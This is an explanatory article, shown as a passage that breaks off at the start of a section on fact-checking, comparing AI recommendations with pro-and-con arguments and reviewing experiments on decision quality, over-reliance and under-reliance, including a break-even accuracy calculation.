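# Asking AI for pros and cons or for a recommendation: effects on decision quality and human reliance

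## What is compared, and how decisions and reliance are measured

People can ask an AI system what to do, or ask it for the pros and cons and decide for themselves. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and medicine have tested both kinds of help in experiments. They mainly study whether people make better decisions, and whether people also make mistakes when the AI does.

A borrower choosing between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage can ask an AI "Which should I choose?" or "What speaks for and against each?" The answer to the first question might name the fixed rate and add a reason or two, such as that her budget has no room for higher payments. The answer to the second is a list of pros and cons. The fixed rate keeps her payments the same for years, but it costs more at first and may carry a fee for early repayment. The variable rate starts cheaper and gets cheaper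 still if rates fall, but a rise could push the payment past what she can afford. Nearly all of these facts could appear in either answer, but with the list the borrower has to weigh them herself.

A *recommendation*, or verdict, is an AI output that names the option to choose or the answer to give, with or without reasons. *Arguments without a recommendation* are factors, evidence or reasons for and against the options, given without naming the one to choose. Several other forms of output don't fit neatly into either category.

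| Form of help | What the borrower would read |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Take the fixed rate. |
| Recommendation with reasons | Take the fixed rate, because a two-point rise would put the variable payment above your budget. |
| Reasons with the answer withheld | A two-point rise would put the variable payment above your budget. |
| Arguments for every option | Points for and against the fixed rate, and points for and against the variable rate. |
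| Raw evidence | The terms of both contracts, a chart of past interest rates, her own income and spending. |
| Stated uncertainty | A 70% chance that the fixed rate costs less over ten years. |

Any of the other forms can also include a statement of uncertainty. Reasons given without the answer are more one-sided than they may seem, since they are the reasons behind one particular answer. The reader can often guess that answer, and if it is wrong, most of the reasons she reads support the wrong choice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three of these forms in one experiment on house prices. Some participants saw a predicted price band with the evidence for it, some saw that evidence with the prediction hidden, and some saw evidence on all three bands with no prediction. The last version follows evaluative AI, Tim Miller's proposal that a system show evidence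 for and against each option a person considers.

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions that people make with a language model's help and sorts the model's part in them into 17 roles. The review lists 19 papers in which the model makes a prediction and explains it, eight in which it supplies a counterargument, and only two in which it supports a person's reasoning under explicit instructions not to give a definitive decision. So researchers have given little attention, as a separate role, to a model that only lays out the considerations and lets the person decide.

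Changing what a user asks for is also different from changing what an interface displays. Most experiments change the display. The researcher decides that one group will see a verdict and another will see arguments, and nobody in either group types a request. The borrower, by contrast, chooses the options and the wording herself. Her wording may reveal which loan she prefers, and after reading the list she can still ask which one to take. The model may also add a recommendation she did not want. Chappidi and colleagues do not count how many studies vary the request, but they describe the inputs people write as a less studied factor and call for research that goes beyond how outputs are displayed. A result about displays is decent evidence about how reading arguments affects people, but weaker evidence about what happens when people ask for them.

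### Counting reliance

*Decision quality* is how good the final decision is. When questions have correct answers, researchers count how many a person gets right or use a score that also accounts for confidence. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave their answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. On a single question, someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. For decisions with no correct answer to check against, such as choosing a mortgage, researchers use substitutes such as consistency or later satisfaction.

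Accuracy does not tell anyone how a person used the AI, which is why researchers also measure reliance. *Over-reliance* means ending with a wrong decision in line with the AI when the AI is wrong. *Under-reliance* means ending with a wrong decision when the AI was right. Studies measure both in slightly different ways. The formulas that Le and colleagues use come to this:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the AI and the person are both wrong}}{\text{cases where the AI is wrong}}$$

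$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong}}{\text{cases where the AI is right}}$$

Le and colleagues define over-reliance in words as making the same decision as the model when the model is wrong, but their formula, read literally, counts every case in which both the person and the model are wrong. These definitions are equivalent with two options but can differ with three price bands. If the model predicts "low", the person picks "medium" and the truth is "high", the formula counts over-reliance even though the person did not follow the model.

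*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance should both be low.

Suppose a person answers ten yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on seven of them. When she reads the AI's recommendations, she follows two of the three wrong ones and rejects one of the seven correct ones. She then reads only arguments on ten similar questions, and the AI is again right on seven. She shares one of the AI's three mistakes and gets three of the other seven questions wrong. The table also includes two people who answer without thinking about the questions.

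| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads recommendations | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 7 |
| Reads arguments only | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 6 |
| Copies the AI every time | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 7 |
| Does the opposite every time | 0 of 3 (0%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 |

Her over-reliance halved, but her decisions got worse. The contrarian in the last row never over-relies on the AI and has the worst results. A fall in over-reliance alone is therefore very weak evidence of better decisions, because anything that makes people trust the AI less will reduce over-reliance, whether or not they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

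The trade-off has an exact form. Every wrong answer a person gives falls either on a case that the AI got wrong or on a case that it got right. If $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $O$ is over-reliance and $U$ is under-reliance by the formulas above, then

$$\text{share of wrong decisions} = (1-p)\,O + p\,U.$$

When a form of help lowers $O$ and raises $U$, decisions improve only if the fall in $O$ is more than $p/(1-p)$ times the rise in $U$. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, that factor is about 2.3. In the example, $U$ rose by 29 percentage points, so $O$ would have had to fall by more than about 68 points, but it fell by only 33.

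Researchers choose how often the AI errs in an experiment, and that choice sets the factor. Le and colleagues picked twelve houses so that the model was wrong on six. At 50% accuracy the factor is 1, so there is a net gain whenever over-reliance falls by more than under-reliance rises. With an AI that is right nine times in ten the factor is 9, and the same change in people's behaviour could easily be a loss. An experiment with a deliberately error-prone AI is therefore a good way to study how people respond to bad advice, but a poor guide to the net benefit of hiding the recommendation of an AI that seldom errs.

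Reliance is also harder to measure when the interface never shows the AI's answer, because people cannot follow a recommendation they have not seen. Le and colleagues still calculate the two fractions for participants who saw only evidence, but they point out that for these groups the fractions measure agreement with the model's prediction. Some of that agreement happens by chance. A person who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will match about half of the AI's mistakes, which counts as 50% over-reliance. So when hiding the AI's answer lowers over-reliance, part of the drop may occur because people had no answer to copy.

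A person who sees an AI's wrong recommendation and makes the same mistake might have made it alone. Some studies therefore use a *human-first order*, in which the person commits to an answer before seeing any AI output, so that researchers can see who changes their mind and in which direction. This order can itself change how much people rely on the AI. According to Le and colleagues, earlier studies found that it reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations, but that radiologists who judged an image first made less use of the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

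The usual argument for letting the person go first is that it guards against *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first answer, number or list of considerations one was shown. In the best-known demonstration, a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below a number apparently picked by a wheel of fortune, and then asked for a best estimate. The average estimate was 45% among people who had seen 65%, and 25% among those who had seen 10%. An AI's recommendation could anchor people in the same way, and presumably so could the first few items on a list of pros and cons.

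### Reasons, advice and decision aids before AI

Psychologists studied how listing reasons affects judgment long before AI could write such lists. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) studied overconfidence. In earlier tests, people were right on only about 75% of the answers they gave a 90% chance of being correct. Koriat and colleagues gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of ten questions, the volunteers just chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers, spending about three minutes on each question. After they wrote the reasons, their stated probabilities came much closer to how often they were right. The remaining overconfidence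 was mostly in answers they rated at 90% or higher.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested whether participants could get the same benefit with less effort. They chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect. Writing a reason against it improved the match between confidence and accuracy, though by less than the full list had. Writing one of each produced an improvement too small to be statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues then asked another 44 people to write one reason for each option *before* choosing, which is roughly the study's closest equivalent to a two-line list of pros and cons. This did not improve the match between confidence and accuracy either.

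They were not sure why, but they had two clues. When people wrote a contrary reason beside a supporting one, it often just qualified the supporting reason. And among people who had listed all their reasons, for and against, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02).

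For an AI that lists arguments, this suggests that a full set of objections to whatever the person already favours may help, but a token objection probably won't. An AI could also come up with the contrary reasons, which people find hard to do. Koriat and colleagues had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the group asked to write contrary reasons, because those 11 had written only or mostly supporting ones. But participants in these experiments came up with every reason themselves, and reading someone else's list takes much less effort. The clearest gain was in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. When they wrote a single contrary reason, the share of correct answers changed only slightly.

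The effect also does not appear in every study. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked some lawyers to think of reasons why they might not achieve the goals they had set for their cases, but this did not make the lawyers' predictions better calibrated.

Considering objections has worked better against anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces, all with more than five years in the trade. The experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel, said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 or about 5,000 German marks, and asked what it was worth. Before asking half of the experts for their estimate, he mentioned that a friend thought the high figure was too high or the low figure too low, and asked what argued against it. All the experts could inspect the car,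 but those not asked for objections still estimated 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after hearing the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those asked for objections, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 marks.

That is a large reduction, and other researchers had found that warning people about anchoring had no effect. But it does not show that the valuations improved, because less anchoring, like less over-reliance, still has to be checked against the right answer. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Thinking of objections moved both groups' valuations closer to 3,300, but it moved those of the experts who had heard the high figure further from 4,500.

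In the paper's second study, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before estimating, the students compared each chance with 20% or 80%, figures that supposedly came from a random device. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. The arguments shifted estimates towards the side they supported, whichever number the student had seen. The size of the anchoring effect did not change detectably, though with 31 people a modest change would have been easy to miss. The objections in the car study may therefore have counteracted the anchor because the experimenter had asked for arguments against it. An AI's list could also be expected to shift readers' judgements, towards whichever side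 has more or better items. If the AI's first suggestion was sound, a list of objections could lead the reader away from it. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was accurate to begin with.

Earlier research had usually treated advice as a recommendation of one option. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) compared that with a recommendation against an option, information about the options, guidance on how to decide, and sympathy. Jarrett (2010), in *How to give advice*, describes the two studies. Hundreds of students read fictional dilemmas, such as which job to apply for, and rated how satisfied they would be with each kind of help from a friend. They consistently preferred information about the options. A new group, who imagined asking an expert, also rated information highest, but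 they liked a recommendation too, especially for investing an inheritance. People who question an AI system have also asked for advice, so they may well be happy with either information or a recommendation. Both studies collected ratings of imagined advice, so they don't show which kind leads to better choices.

Medical researchers have tested something close to a list of pros and cons on a far larger scale. Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos or web pages that explain a health decision and the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, describes them in its plain-language summary *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* as a supplement to talking with a clinician. The latest full review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment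 or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis, Smith and colleagues, 2024), pooled 209 randomised trials published up to March 2022, which covered 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants.

People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that fitted their informed values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13), which is the result nearest to decision quality. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in that figure because only 21 of the trials had data on it. Later regret did not differ. Using an aid during the consultation made it only a minute and a half longer.

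It seems reasonable to expect that an AI that accurately sets out options with their benefits and harms would also help people know more and take a more active part in the decision. It is harder to say whether they would choose better than people given a recommendation, because Stacey and colleagues compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a clinical guideline summary, material on another topic, or nothing. A patient who chooses better with a booklet than without one might have chosen just as well if a doctor had told her which treatment to take.

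## House prices and news stories: evidence for every option against a single recommendation

Unlike the medical researchers, computer scientists have compared lists of evidence directly with recommendations. Several of them set out to test a proposal by Tim Miller. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends who have both shown excellent judgement in the past. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never gives you an answer. When over 100 people at a talk chose between the two, only three preferred Bluster.

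Like Bluster, most decision-support software names an answer and then explains why it is right. Researchers added the explanations hoping people would use them to judge when to trust the software, but in several experiments most people paid little attention to them, and in some the explanations made over-reliance worse. Miller blames the design, because a person who disagrees with the recommendation gets an argument for it and very little about the option she had in mind, so she loses control over what she can examine.

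Miller also thinks that recommendations don't fit the way good decision-makers work. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation that comes only with supporting reasons is of little use for that kind of checking. He considers making people wait for the recommendation a limited improvement, because they still get no help with the other options.

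Miller sketches an alternative for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can look at the other diagnoses in the same way. The software still steers her a little by choosing which three diagnoses to highlight.

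He recommends this for decisions that have medium or high stakes and come up rarely, when a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. For decisions made at scale, he accepts that recommendations may work best. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

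The claim about reliance is the easiest part of the argument to test in an experiment. Miller reasons that if the software gives no recommendation, people have nothing to over-rely or under-rely on. But people can also follow evidence that points the wrong way. The experiments in this section all test Miller's reasoning by changing what the interface displays. Some participants could choose which evidence to open, but none typed a request.

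### Twelve houses in Iowa

Miller's own group ran one of the first tests. Le and colleagues gave participants descriptions of houses from Ames, Iowa, and asked whether each house fell into the low, medium or high price range. They used a statistical quantity called the *weight of evidence* to work out which features spoke for each range. It compares how common a feature $e$ is when a hypothesis $h$ is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

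$$\text{weight of evidence} = \ln \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A feature supports the hypothesis if its number is positive and counts against it if the number is negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of low-priced houses have a poor kitchen but only 20% of other houses do. A poor kitchen is then three times as common among low-priced houses, so its weight of evidence for "low" is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If a fireplace is half as common among low-priced houses, its weight is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. A house with both features has a total weight of about 0.41.

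Converting that total into a probability also requires knowing how common low-priced houses are. If a third of all houses are low-priced, the odds start at 1 to 2. A total weight of 0.41 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.41} \approx 1.5$, which makes them 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the house is low-priced. With the poor kitchen alone, the chance would be 60%. Adding the weights works only if the two features carry separate information. If houses with poor kitchens rarely have fireplaces, one has to calculate the fireplace's weight among houses with poor kitchens.

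Participants didn't have to do this arithmetic. They saw a bar for each of six features: quality of construction, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and central air conditioning. Blue bars supported a price range and red bars counted against it. Participants then divided 100 points among the three ranges according to how likely they thought each was. They earned £4, plus a £2 bonus if they got at least nine of the twelve houses right.

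Each of the 302 participants saw one of three displays. One showed the recommendation and the evidence bars for the predicted range only. Another showed the same bars without the prediction or a label identifying their range. The third showed evidence for every option, with a menu to switch between the bars for low, medium and high.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for one unnamed range | Evidence for all three ranges |
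|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People did better with evidence for all three price ranges than with a recommendation. Over-reliance was about 21 percentage points lower and under-reliance about 7 points higher. Because the model was wrong on exactly half of the houses, the drop in over-reliance outweighed the rise in under-reliance. If Le and colleagues calculated over-reliance using the formula as written, the rates imply that people got about 61% of the houses right with evidence for every option and 54% with a recommendation. They would have got 50% right by copying the model every time.

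The Brier score, which also takes confidence into account, improved from 0.29 to 0.27. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but fairly small, about a third of the standard deviation among participants. Le and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people who saw all the evidence were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The time participants took did not differ detectably, which is somewhat reassuring given Miller's worry about effort.

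When the prediction was hidden, people who saw evidence for one unnamed range agreed with the model's mistakes about as rarely as people who saw evidence for every range. But they also got 41% of the houses wrong when the model was right, more than twice the rate in the recommendation group. They struggled because they had to work out which range the bars were evidence for. In one practice example, all six bars were positive. According to the sample answer, the hidden prediction had to be "medium". It could not be "high", because the quality of construction was only average, and it could not be "low", because then the house's age should have been stronger evidence and its two fireplaces should have counted against the prediction. This reasoning is laborious, and people who explained their choices in a follow-up experiment had often given up on the bars and judged the house from its description.

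Hiding the prediction appears to account for nearly all of the fall in over-reliance, because over-reliance was almost the same in the two groups that did not see it. Adding evidence for the other ranges, with labels, then reversed most of the rise in under-reliance. No group saw both a recommendation and the evidence for all three ranges, so the experiment can't show whether the recommendation needs to be hidden once people have the full evidence. There was also no group without AI help. Some houses the model got wrong would presumably have misled people working alone too, which may explain part of the remaining 53% over-reliance.

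In the follow-up experiment, 95 new participants judged the same houses and wrote down why they chose each answer. On ten of the twelve houses, those given evidence for all three price ranges mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. The evidence also helped some of them notice when the model's prediction was uncertain. For one house, the bars for "low" and "medium" were about equally favourable, and one participant wrote that both were viable but that medium was more balanced overall. The recommendation group could not see near-ties like this because they had bars for only one range. They did sometimes reject the model's recommendation, for example when one participant thought it did not account for a house's age.

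The evidence could also be misleading. For another house, every bar for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". According to Le and colleagues, all the participants chose medium, but the house was in the high range. They had read the evidence correctly and were misled by it rather than by a recommendation, so hiding the recommendation cannot solve this problem. In this respect Miller's claim about reliance is too strong, because people can over-rely on evidence as well as on a recommendation.

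Le and colleagues picked their houses so that such cases would come up. The model was confident in three of its six wrong predictions and unsure in the other three. If a model's confidence reflects its accuracy even roughly, it should make more of its mistakes when it is unsure, which is when evidence for several options could help readers notice them. So the experiment may understate how much the evidence would help people catch an ordinary model's errors.

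The participants' opinions give less support to Miller. People with evidence for every option felt no more in control than people with a recommendation, and the two groups did not differ in trust, difficulty or wish to use the tool again. As Le and colleagues point out, each person saw only one version, and might have had a clearer preference after trying both. The audience at Miller's talk compared both approaches, but only by choosing between two hypothetical friends.

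### Incomes: a test that found no gain

While Le and colleagues' results were coming out, Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University was preparing a separate test that included two of the missing groups. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), he asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a stranger earned more than the median net income. Each participant judged four strangers, using 20 facts about each one, such as age, university degree and number of children. The stakes were higher than in the house-price experiment, with a bonus of up to £6 based on the Brier score. Kornowicz preregistered his hypotheses and predicted that evaluative AI would lead to the best decisions.

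The AI was a simple statistical model that was right on 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool. One group worked without it. The other groups saw its estimated probability, its evidence on both sides, or both. In the evaluative AI group, people saw nothing at first and could press one button for the evidence in favour of a high income and another for the evidence against. The evidence appeared as bar charts, with a written version below because people in a pretest had not understood the charts well.

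| | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The results do not favour Miller's view, since the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so they do not show that evaluative AI does harm. The study could also easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Le and colleagues found, because individual scores based on only four estimates are very noisy and Kornowicz chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect.

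One likely reason is that some people did not open all the evidence, a risk Miller had conceded. Only 57 of the 91 opened both sides for every stranger. However, the group shown the same evidence from the start did not clearly do better than people without AI, so unread evidence can't be the full explanation. The AI was also only slightly more accurate than people working alone, with a Brier score of 0.178 against their 0.200, and 44% of those people did better than it.

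Kornowicz also asked people how they had made their estimates. Those without AI named about three of the 20 facts on average, and those with evaluative AI named 1.6. He suspects that people with AI help left some of the thinking to the system, even when it gave no recommendation. They may also have written about the AI in place of the facts, since about half of those who saw evidence mentioned it in their answers. What people write afterwards is only a rough record of what they considered.

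The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why one found a benefit and the other didn't. The number of options may matter. With three price ranges, showing evidence for each gives the reader two more sets of bars than a recommendation with its reasons. With two options, evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one, so the "pros" and "cons" are one explanation sorted into two columns. A reader who compares the lengths of the bars can roughly guess what the model would recommend. The AI's accuracy may also matter, and another experiment varied it.

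### News stories, with a better and a worse AI

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The task is easy, and people in pilot studies got about 80% right without help. Half of the conditions used an AI that was right on 90% of the items, and the other half used one that was right on 65%. The researchers told participants what accuracy to expect. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's output and could then change their answer.

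The AI helped in one of three roles. As a *Recommender*, it named a category and highlighted words in the story that counted for and against that category. As an *Analyzer*, it highlighted the words for and against each of the three categories and marked two as likely instead of naming one. As a *Devil's Advocate*, it highlighted only words that counted against the participant's answer and pointed to another category worth considering, even when it would have given the same answer as the participant.

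When the AI was 90% accurate, people were more accurate with the Recommender than with the Analyzer (p < 0.001) or the Devil's Advocate (p < 0.05). This is unsurprising, since someone who gets 80% right alone can reach 90% by copying the AI. People also under-relied on the AI less with the Recommender than with the other two roles.

With the 65% AI, the Analyzer had the highest accuracy, but its lead was statistically significant only over the Devil's Advocate (p < 0.001), not over the Recommender. Over-reliance, however, was significantly lower with the Analyzer than with the Recommender (p < 0.001). When the AI is wrong, Ma and colleagues count any wrong answer as over-reliance, even if the person chose a different wrong category. So people using the Analyzer gave more correct answers to the items the AI got wrong, and didn't just agree with it less.

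Part of the gain came from cases where the person started with the correct category and the 65% AI did not. The Analyzer and the Devil's Advocate led to better final answers than the Recommender in these cases, and also when the person and the AI both started out wrong. Ma and colleagues did not run significance tests on these comparisons because splitting the answers this way left too few in each group.

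The Devil's Advocate, which supplied only objections, raised under-reliance at both accuracy levels, probably because people began to doubt correct answers that the AI shared. This fits older research on listing reasons, in which objections shifted people's judgements whether or not those judgements had been sound. Participants were also reluctant to keep using the Devil's Advocate, whichever AI was behind it.

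These results need some care, partly because each of the six conditions had only a little over 20 people. The 90% AI was wrong on just two of the 20 items, so its over-reliance rates depend on how people handled two news stories. Besides giving arguments, the Analyzer marked two of the three categories as likely, which effectively advised people to rule one out. Miller's proposal allows this kind of narrowing, and it could have helped a good deal when the AI's top-ranked category was wrong and its second was right. The experiment can't separate the effect of the narrowing from the effect of the evidence.

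The AI with 65% accuracy was also less accurate than the people it advised. A group that ignored it would have done quite well, so people did better without its recommendation partly because its advice was bad. Someone choosing how an AI should help in real use would first ask whether to use one this inaccurate at all.

### The break-even point

The news experiment suggests that a recommendation works better when the AI is accurate, and that arguments work better, or at least no worse, when it is inaccurate. A simple calculation shows why this should happen and roughly how accurate the AI must be for a recommendation to work better.

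Take an AI with accuracy $p$, and suppose that showing arguments in place of its recommendation lowers over-reliance by $\Delta O$ and raises under-reliance by $\Delta U$. It follows from the earlier formula for the share of wrong decisions that, in a task with two options, arguments lead to better decisions when

$$p \times \Delta U < (1-p) \times \Delta O.$$

The two sides are equal at the break-even accuracy

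$$p^{*} = \frac{\Delta O}{\Delta O + \Delta U}.$$

Arguments work better than a recommendation when the AI's accuracy is below $p^{*}$, and worse when it is above. In the house-price experiment, $\Delta O$ was 73.9 − 53.3 = 20.6 percentage points and $\Delta U$ was 24.4 − 17.8 = 6.6 points, so $p^{*}$ was 20.6 / 27.2, or about 76%. The table applies the same two changes to AIs of different accuracy.

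| AI accuracy | Mistakes avoided per 100 decisions | Mistakes added per 100 decisions | Net effect of showing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.3 | 3.3 | 7.0 fewer mistakes |
| 65% | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.9 fewer mistakes |
| 76% | 4.9 | 5.0 | about even |
| 90% | 2.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 more mistakes |
| 95% | 1.0 | 6.3 | 5.2 more mistakes |

Most of the benefit disappears at high accuracy because an accurate AI makes few mistakes for anyone to catch.

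The 76% figure is only an illustration, and for the house-price experiment it is best read as an upper bound. The task had three options, so a person who rejected the model's wrong answer could still choose the other wrong one. If Le and colleagues counted only agreement with the model as over-reliance, some of the 20.6-point reduction came from people switching to the other wrong answer. If a quarter of the people who stopped following the model's wrong predictions did this, the true reduction would be 15.4 points and the break-even accuracy would be 70%. If half did, the break-even accuracy would be 61%.

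The calculation holds the two rates fixed, but they may also change with the AI's accuracy. People who know that an AI is right nine times in ten will probably follow its recommendation more often, including when it is wrong. Hiding the recommendation would then remove more over-reliance, but it would also withhold more good advice, and it is hard to guess which change would be larger. Le and colleagues also made sure that half of the model's errors were confident ones. If an ordinary model makes its errors mostly when it is unsure, people reading the evidence may catch more of them, which would raise the break-even point. Finally, the calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, although in many real decisions a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no, or the other way round.

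Even so, the other two experiments are roughly consistent with a break-even point in this region. The recommendation did better in the news task at 90% accuracy, and the Analyzer did slightly better at 65%. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, and he found no significant difference. This is weak support, because a small experiment can easily find no difference for other reasons. The exact break-even point would also vary by task.

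The comparison also depends on how good the arguments are. The evidence in all three experiments consisted of single features or highlighted words, in one case with a written summary. A highlighted word such as "senate" gives some support for "politics", but it isn't an argument the reader can follow and check. Language models can write out a full case for each side, which could lead people to catch more errors or to believe more of them.

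### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usefulness of an explanation can depend a lot on the task. It reports three studies with university students in science and engineering. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer, so the studies test what is worth adding to a recommendation, not what happens when the interface withholds it.

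In the first study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each student chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was either text by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Students could change their answer at each step.

| | Before AI | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
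|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. The study is small, so its results, especially the null ones, deserve caution, but the combination is worrying for anyone who hopes that giving reasons will help people spot errors.

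For the second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students, in five groups of 20, ten harder puzzles chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students without AI got 24.6% correct, while the groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a text explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference to these scores. Students with text explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 38% for those with probabilities, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across all the AI groups).

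The third study used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and its result was very different. Each of the 80 students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What students saw beside the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
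| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with the language model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so under-reliance and over-reliance both fell. If those rates held, the explanations would help at any level of AI accuracy. These students were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. In the house-price task, hiding the recommendation lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance. The logic questions show that people can avoid this trade-off when they receive something that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

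It is less clear why these explanations worked. Explanations of logic questions may be easier to check, because a reader can compare them with the text of the question but has to translate a description of shapes back into the picture. This can't fully account for the result, since the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. The puzzles and the logic questions also used different AI models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. Each group had only 20 students, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, and one of the two is probably a copying error. The accuracy advantage does not depend on that figure alone, since the explanation group was also more accurate in separate comparisons with each of the other groups.

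If the best form of help depends on how likely the AI is to be right, a system could choose it case by case. Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could recommend an answer when it is confident and only analyse the options when it is not. Cohen and colleagues applied a related rule to the answers they had already collected for the visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer when the AI's top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% in the group that saw probabilities. They did not test the rule with new participants, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

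Any such rule works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a system that used confidence to decide when to make a recommendation would have recommended many of them.

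## Fact-checking with a language model that argues both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first close tests of a language model that argues both sides. They used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to help people decide whether claims were true or false.

Si and colleagues recruited 80 participants online, gave each of them 20 difficult claims, half of them true, and discouraged them from looking anything up. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two separate sentences of Wikipedia.

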